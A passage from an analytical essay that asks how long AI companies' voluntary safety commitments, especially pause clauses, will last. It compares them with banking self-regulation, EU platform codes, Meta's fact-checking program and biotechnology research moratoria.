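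The alliance also set nearer deadlines. Within 18 months of joining, a bank had to set targets for 2030, starting with the most polluting industries it financed. Within 36 months, its targets had to cover all or most of nine listed sectors, including coal, oil and gas, and cement. It had to publish its progress every year and explain any departure from the alliance's guidelines on setting targets.

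From the start, the campaign group BankTrack complained that members didn't have to begin cutting their fossil fuel finance at once, and Canary Media's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance's carbon commitment* noted that the alliance had no capacity to enforce its rules. The alliance still grew quickly, and at one point UNEP FI counted 145 members with 41% of the world's banking assets. More than half had set 2030 targets for particular sectors based on the 1.5°C goal, which no bank had done before the launch. These targets are evidence that banks complied with the alliance's rules, but not that they restrained their lending, because setting a target is much easier than turning away a borrower.

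The departures began after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December, followed by Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America before the end of the year, Morgan Stanley on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan on 7 January. These were the six largest American banks, and they all left in about a month. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, had praised the commitment at its launch as an example of leadership. Canada's biggest banks left later in January.

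In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. The old rules said banks "shall" set targets, while the new ones only "recommended" it, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. The temperature goal became well below 2°C, "striving for 1.5". Leasing Life's *Net zero banks turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target* reported that members would also no longer have to include their capital markets business, such as arranging bond sales, in their targets. BusinessGreen's *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements* reported that one bank, Triodos, left because it thought the new rules were too weak.

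The looser rules may have been meant to keep the big banks in, but HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. On 27 August the steering group asked members to vote on ending membership and turning the alliance into published guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. It was the second such climate group to stop work that year. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative had suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January (ESG Dive, 2025).

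AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) puts the alliance's peak membership at nearly 150, and Argus Media still counted more than 120 members at the time of the April vote. The alliance had kept about four-fifths of its peak membership but none of the six largest American banks. For AI, retention of the largest members is the more useful measure, since a few leading developers account for most of the risk that pause clauses address.

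### LIBOR, the rate that banks set for themselves

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, lasted much longer. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran it from 1986, and it eventually helped set payments on hundreds of trillions of dollars of loans and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). Every working day, each bank on a panel of large banks estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The organizers discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. A bank didn't have to show that it had borrowed at the rate it gave.

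This gave banks two reasons to lie. First, their own traders held contracts whose value depended on the rate. Suppose sixteen banks report and the average uses the middle eight. If one of those eight changes its estimate by 0.04 percentage points and stays in the middle group, LIBOR moves by 0.005 points. On $100 billion of three-month contracts, that is worth about $1.25 million. Second, during the financial crisis, a bank could look healthier by reporting a low estimate, because a high one would have suggested it was in trouble.

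*Governing Financial Markets* treats the association as a typical self-regulator, with the usual strengths and weaknesses. The association's committees knew the market well and could act faster than a government agency, but they made and enforced rules for their own member banks.

In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about £290 million over false estimates, and other banks later paid more. A government review led by the regulator Martin Wheatley recommended taking LIBOR away from the association. From April 2013 British law regulated both running the rate and submitting estimates to it, and a new administrator took over in early 2014.

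LIBOR ended despite regulation, because banks were making too few of the loans it was supposed to measure. In 2017 the British regulator said it would stop pressing banks to submit estimates after 2021. Most versions of the rate ended in 2021, and the main dollar versions ended in mid-2023. Its replacements, such as SOFR in the United States, use prices from actual transactions.

LIBOR would have looked like a success for more than two decades to anyone who judged it only by its wording. Outsiders had trouble seeing that banks were cheating because they had little to compare the banks' estimates with. They face the same difficulty when a company tests its own models and publishes only its conclusions. A long record of apparent compliance by such companies should therefore count for less than the same record under outside checks.

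### Why broker self-regulation has lasted

Finance also has one of the oldest systems of self-regulation in the United States. Stock exchanges and brokers' associations write rules for their members and discipline those who break them. The main body for brokers is now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), formed in 2007 from an older brokers' association and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA oversaw nearly 4,700 firms in 2010. *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (Tuch, 2015) compares FINRA to the bodies that govern lawyers and accountants.

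The system has lasted because a statute backs it. Under securities laws that date from 1934, brokers must register with FINRA or a similar body, and the SEC inspects these bodies and approves their rules. A broker that dislikes the rules can lobby against them, but it can't leave and stay in business. Goldman Sachs faced no such barrier when it left the climate alliance. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the agency's power to a "well oiled" shotgun behind the door. Omarova thinks the exchanges and FINRA are so closely tied to the SEC that they work as quasi-governmental bodies.

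Durable regulators haven't always supervised well. Irwin (2012), in *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets*, points out that neither the SEC nor FINRA acted against Bernard Madoff's huge fraud until he confessed in 2008. FINRA passes any test based on survival, but its record on the effect test is mixed.

Regulators can sometimes get results without compulsory membership. In 2005 the big derivatives dealers had a dangerous backlog of improperly documented trades. After an industry group drew attention to it, federal regulators set milestones for clearing it and hinted at formal rules if the dealers missed them. By the end of 2006, the dealers had cleared most of the backlog. This was a voluntary effort with a legal backstop, but the task was narrow, everyone could measure progress, and no dealer had to give up a profitable line of business.

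FINRA is the model for the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring. FINRA's record is a reasonable guide to how long that body will last if a law requires AI developers to belong to it. If they can leave when they like, the body will have the same weakness Cox saw in the investment bank program.

### Could banks become a "community of fate"?

Omarova asks whether banks could ever govern themselves as the nuclear industry does. Her answer depends on whether banks see themselves as a "community of fate", an industry whose members believe they will survive or fail together. This is close to shared exposure, but it also requires the firms to recognize that exposure.

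She argues that banks lack this belief, even though derivatives have tied the largest ones so closely that one failure can bring down others. The industry is too varied, since a small local lender has little in common with a global trading firm. Public anger is also more diffuse after a financial crisis than after a chemical leak, partly because people disagree about whom to blame. Most importantly, governments cannot abolish banking and have shown that they will rescue it, whereas nuclear operators feared after Three Mile Island that another accident would shut them all down.

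Omarova would try to change these incentives by law. Firms that deal in complex financial products would come under a separate regulatory regime. They would lose access to deposit insurance and emergency public lending, so that they could fail, and they would have to pay into a common fund that supported the system when one of them did. The government would also threaten to ban certain products, or to require approval for each one, if the industry didn't control its risks. The threat would have to be believable, which is difficult when firms can move their business abroad. Omarova presents the proposal as an intellectual experiment and doesn't claim that it would necessarily work.

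Other legal scholars liked parts of the plan. Schwarcz, in *Financial Industry Self-Regulation*, agreed that mutual insurance would make firms bear more of the risk they create, but thought the insurance should be international and shouldn't entirely replace the public safety net. Zaring (2011), in *Fateful Bankers*, worried that the plan would keep new competitors out. He also doubted that finance resembles industries in which public anger at one firm spreads to the rest.

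AI companies meet some of her conditions better than banks do. They have no equivalent of deposit insurance, only a handful of them build the most capable models, and a deadly accident would probably provoke the focused anger that a financial crisis doesn't. But they can move some of their business abroad, and no government has credibly threatened to ban their products if self-regulation fails. They also share the incentive problem she finds in finance, that riskier activity pays better. On her account, an AI community of fate is possible but would need substantial legal support.

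### Did politics or competition break the climate pledges?

Defenders of AI commitments can object that politics ended the climate alliance, so its collapse is weak evidence about competition. The first banks left in December 2024, within weeks of the US election, when nothing about the competition between banks had suddenly changed. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers had accused members of breaching antitrust rules. ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C* also connects the departures to political pressure, particularly in the United States.

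This objection is convincing for the American departures but less so for what followed. The alliance's chair said the looser rules reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy (Furness, 2025, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*). If a bank's clients aren't cutting their emissions, the bank can meet its target only by turning some of them away, and a competitor can take them. Barclays said it left because most of the global banks had already gone. The banks had allowed for something like this in their original commitment statement, which said they could succeed only if their clients and others also played their part. So political pressure seems to have started the collapse, and the fear of acting alone then helped it spread.

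AI companies face competition, which Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its promise to pause alone. Political pressure could strengthen or weaken commitments, since California's law pushes companies to keep their frameworks, while governments also want their own companies to stay ahead. Antitrust exposure depends on the kind of promise. A company that writes its own framework has made no agreement with its rivals, but if several developers agreed to pause together, lawmakers could accuse them of colluding to hold back products. The climate alliance is therefore a better guide to a joint pause than to one company's promise, for which the investment bank program and LIBOR are more relevant.

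Three failures in three voluntary schemes are not enough to conclude that the survival rate in finance is zero. These cases are famous because they ended badly, and the clearing of the derivatives backlog, which went well, is much less known. Even if the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true survival rate would run from zero to about 71%.

| Case | Dates | Duration | Outcome |
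|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks | 2004 to September 2008 | About 4 years | Bear Stearns complied and still collapsed; Cox closed the program |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | April 2021 to October 2025 | About 4½ years | Biggest American banks left from December 2024; members loosened the rules in April 2025 and later voted to close |
| LIBOR without statutory regulation | 1986 to April 2013 | About 27 years | Banks submitted false estimates; Britain regulated the rate, and transaction-based rates later replaced it |
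| Self-regulation of exchanges and brokers under federal law | 1934 to the present | About 92 years | Still operating, with compulsory membership for brokers and SEC oversight; missed the Madoff fraud |

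## The case for social media as the model

Google, Meta and Microsoft all have AI safety frameworks, and all three had already made voluntary promises to the European Union about their online platforms. A forecaster who uses those promises as the reference class doesn't have to argue that an AI company resembles a bank or a chemical plant, because some of the companies are the same. AI and social media also share some owners and investors. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, while Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and Google has one in Anthropic. Both industries change their products much faster than governments write rules, and they deal with many of the same governments.

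People who compare AI with social media usually want legislation. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin argued in The New York Times in March 2023 that social media was humanity's first contact with AI, and that humanity lost. At a Senate hearing two months later, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had missed its chance to act on social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. They clearly didn't expect companies' promises to be enough, though they weren't forecasting how long a promise would last.

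The platforms' record is also unusually well measured. Outsiders ran the same kind of test on one of their promises seven times in six years.

### The code on illegal hate speech

On 31 May 2016, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and Google's YouTube signed a three-page code of conduct with the European Commission, the EU's executive. Their main commitment was to review most posts within 24 hours of users reporting them as hate speech, and to remove the illegal ones.

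*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how the Commission checked this. For about six weeks in each round, civil society organizations looked for posts they considered illegal and reported them as ordinary users would. If a company ignored a report, the organization reported the post again through a special channel for "trusted flaggers". The organizations recorded how the companies responded and sent the data to the Commission. Twelve organizations made 600 reports in the first round, according to the European Commission (2016). In the seventh round, in spring 2022, 36 organizations made 3,634.

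| Round | Results published | Assessed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| Fourth | February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| Fifth | June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| Sixth | October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| Seventh | November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

Until 2020, the EU's code of conduct on hate speech looked like a success. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) credited it with quick progress. Some of the credit may belong to a 2017 German law that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to deal with illegal posts.

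Facebook, Instagram and Twitter then got slower at assessing reports. Between the 2020 and 2022 results, the share assessed within a day fell from 95.7% to 63.8% at Facebook, from 91.8% to 56.9% at Instagram, and from 76.6% to 54.3% at Twitter. (The earlier Instagram and Twitter figures come from the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2020).) Musk can't explain Twitter's decline, because the 2022 test ended five months before he bought the company. TikTok got faster, and YouTube removed 90.4% of the reported posts in the last round, its best result.

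The average share of reports assessed within a day fell by 26 percentage points in two years, but none of the companies broke their promise. The code committed them to assess only a majority of reports that quickly, and the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) noted that they all still met that target. An AI framework could weaken in the same way, because a company could give its testers less time or use weaker tests and still test every model as promised.

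Even these figures may be too favorable, because the Commission told the companies roughly when each test would take place. "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the testing period, one participant told Michalon. Some of the organizations therefore ran extra tests at other times. In one set, with few exceptions, the companies were less likely to remove posts within a day than in the official rounds. In another set, run in 2021, they mostly did worse on every measure. A Commission official conceded that the companies probably knew about the official tests but doubted that this changed their behavior.

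The unofficial tests covered fewer countries, which makes the comparison less certain. In one, the platforms assessed 98% of reports from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of those from Romania, so the mix of countries can change the result a lot. Removal rates are also hard to interpret because the companies sometimes disagreed that a post was illegal or broke their rules. Facebook disputed 15.5% of the reports it received in 2022.

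The Commission ran no official test for the next three and a half years. During that time, the Digital Services Act took effect. This EU law makes platforms deal with illegal content and makes the largest ones assess and reduce wider risks. A revised hate speech code became part of the Act's framework on 20 January 2025, and independent auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms follow it. In the first test under the revised code, in late 2025, platforms removed 60.6% of the reported posts, according to Szczepanski's *Online Hate Moderation* (2026). The Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns against comparing the new results with the old ones, because the method has changed.

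### The code on disinformation

The EU's other code, on disinformation, began in 2018, and its signatories agreed to a stronger version in 2022. Each company chooses which of the code's measures to carry out, such as labeling posts that fact-checkers dispute or giving researchers access to data.

Twitter signed the stronger version in 2022 and left in May 2023, about seven months after Musk took over. The EU had already criticized Twitter's first report as "short of data", according to The Verge Today. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the Digital Services Act would make fighting disinformation a legal obligation from 25 August, according to the European law journal eucrim.

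The other big companies stayed but promised less. In January 2025, shortly before the code came under the Act, they submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares these lists with the ones from 2022. The average number of measures accepted per service fell by 31%, from about 77 to 53 out of a possible 132. The number of accepted measures that supported fact-checkers fell by 64%, and Google and Microsoft dropped theirs completely.

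Some of the cuts had a plausible excuse. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they no longer needed measures on political advertising because they had banned it. Democracy Reporting International wasn't persuaded, because a company still has to identify political ads to enforce a ban and can report on how well it does so.

The timing of the withdrawals suggests another reason for them. From 1 July 2025, auditors would check every commitment that a company had kept on its list, so a vague promise that had carried little risk could now lead to a bad audit. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from several measures, and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too open to interpretation. AI companies have a similar incentive to promise less now that California's Senate Bill 53 requires them to follow their own frameworks. Some will probably do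 so as such laws take effect, though the promises that remain may be more reliable.

TikTok said it would keep some of its remaining fact-checking commitments only if its competitors kept theirs. If Meta withdraws, TikTok can drop those commitments without breaking its word. An EU official said of Meta that "we cannot force them to stay", according to Digital Journal.

It's hard to tell whether the commitments that survived do much good. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compares the platforms' own reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. The fact-checkers rated their work with Meta and Google as good or fair, and with TikTok as poor. But they rarely learned whether a fact-check had led to a label or made a false post less visible. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, objects that the code never defined success. Counts of labels and deleted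 posts show that a company acted, but not that fewer people saw false claims.

The two codes give opposite base rates. All four companies that signed the hate speech code in 2016, including X, still take part ten years later. Five big platform companies signed the stronger disinformation code in 2022, and none of them kept its full list of commitments for three years. The industry and the regulator were the same, so choosing "promises by social media companies" as the reference class doesn't settle the forecast. The difference may come from what the companies promised. The hate speech code set a low target and covered posts that were already illegal, whereas much disinformation is legal.

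The result also depends on what counts as keeping the promise. If staying in the disinformation code is enough, four of the five succeeded. Either way, the five cases aren't independent, as TikTok's condition shows.

### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

In December 2016, a month after a US election in which false stories had spread widely on Facebook, the company started working with outside fact-checkers. Facebook's *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (2016) describes the original plan, in which Facebook would use user reports and other signals to choose which stories to send to the fact-checkers, then flag the ones they disputed. Fact-checkers later rated posts, and Meta decided what to do about them. It could show a post to fewer people, add context or notify those who had shared it. In 2016, Facebook called its plans "first steps" and said it would extend them over time, but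 it didn't promise to keep them for any set period.

Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's American fact-checking program on 7 January 2025, just over eight years after it began and two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's past threats, Trump answered "Probably", according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025).

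Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, modeled on X's system. Users write notes that add context to a post, and Meta publishes a note only if people who normally disagree find it helpful. After a year and a half, Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes in the United States. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and argues that the numbers are little evidence of whether the system works. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) cites an analysis in which notes reached 3% of flagged posts on Instagram, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta says that Community Notes has twice the coverage that fact-checking had.

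Meta kept the fact-checkers in other countries, but it may not keep them for long. In September 2026 it announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and said the notes could gradually replace fact-checking there, which would affect 14 organizations, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of fact-checkers in the region. In *Statement on Meta's Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, urged the company not to treat the notes as a direct replacement, but Meta doesn't have to follow that advice.

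Fact-checking failed the wording test in the United States even though it wasn't losing Meta customers to competitors and cost little compared with the company's revenue. Facebook had adopted it when critics wanted the company to do more about false stories, and dropped it when the incoming president's party wanted it to do less. A forecaster should therefore ask who originally wanted an AI commitment and whether those people will still have influence in three years.

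### What happened in older media industries

In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) draw a more hopeful lesson from history. They compare digital platforms with movies, video games, radio and television advertising, and the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. These industries had also faced complaints about harmful content or biased search results.

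Two examples turned out very differently. After American senators held hearings on violent video games in 1993 and threatened to legislate, game publishers set up a ratings board, which has operated since 1994. Airlines that owned flight booking systems listed their own flights first, and the US government banned the practice in 1984.

In a January 2021 magazine article, *Social Media Companies Should Self-Regulate. Now*, the three researchers advised social media companies to form an industry coalition while regulation was still only a threat. They argued that the experience of television, movies and video games showed that effective self-regulation could benefit both companies and society, and keep government regulators away.

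By this standard AI companies started at a good time, because they published their first frameworks before any law required them. But starting early doesn't ensure that companies keep their commitments. Over the two years after the article appeared, the platforms got slower at assessing hate speech, and the EU passed its law anyway. This isn't a fair test of the advice, since the platforms never formed the kind of coalition the researchers had in mind. The video game commitment was also easy to keep, because a rating seldom stops a publisher from selling a game, so like the chemical and nuclear programs, it's weak evidence about pause clauses.

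### Are AI safeguards too different?

The obvious objection to the social media comparison is that people disagree about what others should be allowed to say online, but hardly anyone defends a right to instructions for making a biological weapon. Republicans called content moderation censorship and welcomed Meta's decision. It's hard to imagine a similar campaign against a bioweapons filter.

This is a good reason not to give Meta's reversal much weight, but it doesn't explain the decline in the hate speech tests between 2020 and 2022, when the EU was preparing a stricter law and wanted platforms to do more. One group of testers blamed the pandemic for distracting the companies. In the last round, the companies removed 69.6% of posts that called for murder or violence against a group, and 59.1% of posts that used defamatory words or pictures about one. They did somewhat better where there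 was presumably more agreement, but still left up almost a third of the most serious posts.

Politicians who agree on a safeguard also don't necessarily agree on what to give up for it. Those who want a bioweapons filter may still object if an American company delays a model for six months to build the filter while a Chinese competitor releases its own model. The objection to the social media comparison is therefore stronger for promises to install filters than for pause clauses.

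Another objection is that social media platforms cause harm gradually. People can't tell from any single day that a company has become too slow to remove hate speech, so the company can let its standards slip without much risk. A disaster caused by an AI model would be sudden and obvious, so companies have more reason to prevent one. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, fits this pattern because it reduced serious accidents but not pollution.

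However, AI companies also get little feedback before the first disaster. A company that tests a model carelessly and releases it will usually see nothing go wrong, because most models wouldn't cause a disaster even without careful testing. The social media record may therefore be the better guide to how AI companies behave before a disaster, while the chemical and nuclear records may be the better guide to how they behave after one.

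A more serious limitation is that the platforms never promised to hold back a product. Reviewing posts and paying fact-checkers cost money, but neither required a company to let a competitor get ahead. If companies abandon promises that are this easy to keep, they may be even less likely to keep a harder one. On the other hand, an easy promise can be one that nobody at the company cares about, whereas many people who work at AI companies believe their models could be dangerous.

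| Commitment | Dates | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU hate speech code before it came under the Digital Services Act | May 2016 to January 2025 | About 8½ years | All original signatories stayed; share of reports assessed within a day rose from 40% to 90.4%, then fell to 64.4% |
| EU disinformation code before it came under the Act | 2018 to July 2025 | About 7 years | Remaining big platforms cut their commitments by 31% in January 2025 |
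| Twitter's participation in the stronger disinformation code | 2022 to May 2023 | Less than a year | Withdrew after Musk bought the company |
| Meta's fact-checking program in the United States | December 2016 to January 2025 | About 8 years | Meta replaced it with Community Notes, which it is now testing in Latin America |

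## The case for biotechnology moratoria as the model

Biologists have promised several times to hold back work because it might be dangerous. They have stopped experiments that they knew how to do, and badly wanted to do, because they weren't sure the results would be safe. An AI company that adopts a pause clause makes the same kind of promise. Chemical companies, nuclear utilities and social media platforms never made one about their products.

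In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It cited human germline modification and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus more dangerous) as precedents, technologies that society had already paused. The oldest example is the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* gives the strong version of that story, in which scientists earned the public's trust by pausing their work voluntarily and avoided legislation by writing their own rules.

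### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters, and the biologist Robert Pollack warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer-causing genes. Berg suspended the work that winter.

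*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes the consequences of this decision. By June 1972 Mertz had found an easy way to make recombinant molecules and could have been the first to clone a gene, but she sterilized the molecules instead. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall from Berg's, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco used the method on other DNA. They cloned genes first and became the technique's legal inventors.

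Their success made the risk much more immediate. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to each other. The deferral would last until the hazards were better assessed or there was a way to stop the molecules from spreading. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next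 year.

The letter had no legal force, and many scientists protested. But the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, seven months into the moratorium, about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work under graded precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them.

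The Asilomar agreement that replaced the original moratorium was less stable. NIH didn't issue its guidelines until 23 June 1976, almost 16 months after Asilomar. Fredrickson, then NIH's director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". This was one reason he released the guidelines before finishing the environmental review that the law seemed to require. Official rules replaced voluntary restraint 23 months after the original letter, when that restraint was already weakening. Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally stood for 29 months, so even the best-known success in biology doesn't show that voluntary restraint can last that long without official rules.

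The NIH guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledged. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded scientists, though other federal agencies soon adopted them. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978, but none reached a floor vote.

NIH then loosened the rules in steps, as many scientists came to believe that they had exaggerated the risks. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that in July 1981 NIH exempted experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. In spring 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

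The guidelines fail the wording test, but counting that as a broken promise would be unfair if the danger had turned out to be small. That is hard to establish because the people who want to do the work usually help judge the evidence, as molecular biologists did at NIH and AI companies do under their own frameworks.

### The flu pauses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared an accident, or that somebody would copy the work to make a weapon. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

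The influenza researchers who paused work on more transmissible H5N1 viruses in January 2012 kept extending the pause until they ended it on 23 January 2013, although those with US government funding still had to wait for new rules. No signatory is known to have broken it. But the two teams whose experiments prompted the pause had already made their viruses, and they published their results while it was in effect. The AI equivalent would be a company that paused after releasing its model.

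The US government imposed a longer pause on 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that were likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, once the government had a new process for reviewing such projects.

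This was mostly a funder's decision, so it provides little evidence about whether people keep their own promises. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, list it among recent events that seem to suggest scientists can't regulate themselves effectively, but they still think self-regulation is feasible because of what happened in the 1970s.

### Editing human embryos

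Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg that the resulting child can pass on. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers turned a bacterial defense system called CRISPR into an editing tool. *Trust in Science* points out that biologists responded as they had in the 1970s, with informal talks, a published letter and then a conference. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The organizers set no end date and had no power to enforce the declaration.

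In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, wrote in *Nature* that governments should adopt a global moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Governments didn't agree on one, though many countries already prohibited creating babies from edited embryos.

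A moratorium on a whole field fails if even one capable person ignores it. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 1% chance per year of going ahead. With 40 laboratories, the chance that all of them wait for a year is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. With 400 laboratories, it is about 2%. Gene editing was cheap enough for many laboratories to attempt, while very few could do the flu experiments.

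This failure doesn't necessarily count against pause clauses, because He Jiankui hadn't made the promise he was accused of ignoring. To predict whether an AI company will keep its own promise, a forecaster should count the scientists who did promise to hold back, and their record is much better. But those scientists had little to lose when He went ahead, while an AI company has more to lose when a rival does.

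### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and immune systems might not recognize it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such an organism could spread unchecked and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody build one and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

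The call to prevent mirror life had wide support by 2026. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees", but adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. The dispute is partly about where to stop research, because work on mirror molecules could also lead to new medicines. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict research toward mirror organisms.

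No one can build a mirror bacterium yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might manage it in 10 to 30 years, so most of the call's supporters have given up little so far. This may be the best time to make such a promise, because nobody has yet built a company around the forbidden product. But two years without a defector are weak evidence of restraint, as they would be for any pledge that hasn't yet come under pressure.

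### What the pauses have in common

| Case | Dates | Who agreed to wait | Known defectors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | July 1974 to February 1975 | Eleven signatories, then the whole field | None | Asilomar agreement, then NIH guidelines in June 1976 |
| H5N1 pause | January 2012 to January 2013 | 39 flu researchers | None | US rules on which projects to fund |
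| US funding pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | Mostly imposed by the government | None | New government review process |
| Restraint on heritable editing | Since December 2015 | Summit organizers and much of the field | He Jiankui, 2018 | Prosecution in China; no global moratorium |
| Call not to build mirror bacteria | Since December 2024 | 38 scientists, then many others | None | Still under discussion |

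Only the first two cases were voluntary pauses in which a defined group stopped work it could already do. Both held, but with only two cases, the 95% confidence interval, calculated as before, includes true success rates as low as 16%. Neither pause lasted more than about a year, so they're a poor guide to whether a company will keep a promise for three years.

The scientific communities behind the biotechnology moratoria were small. Most of the leading molecular biologists could fit into one conference center, and they knew each other well enough to notice if somebody cheated. The few companies that build the most capable AI models are similar in this respect, though a company can train a model in secret more easily than a scientist can publish a forbidden experiment.

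Scientists also depend on funders, who can cut off their grants, and on journals, which can refuse their papers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists support from such gatekeepers among the conditions that seem to help self-governance succeed. AI companies don't need a journal's approval to sell a model. Their investors could in principle act as NIH did, but investors generally want the next model sooner.

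The pauses that ended well also led to official rules. The biologists in 1974 didn't have to maintain their moratorium indefinitely, because they had asked for a meeting and for guidelines in the same letter that announced it. An AI pause clause includes no such path to official rules. Even California's Senate Bill 53 leaves the developer to decide what its framework says about pausing. On this comparison, a forecaster should ask whether a government is likely to replace the promise with official rules within a year or two, and if not, considerably lower the estimated chance that the promise will hold.

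### How much money was at stake?

Skeptics can object that the biologists gave up experiments, while an AI company would have to give up revenue. The dates mostly support this objection. Yi describes a *New York Times* article from May 1974, two months before the moratorium, that imagined bacteria producing insulin for diabetics. That November, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Most of the field didn't yet know about the patent, and Berg worried that publicity about it would derail the safety discussions at Asilomar. So scientists and universities could already see the commercial possibilities, but no company had to delay a product because of the moratorium. Boyer didn't found Genentech until April 1976, more than a year after the moratorium ended.

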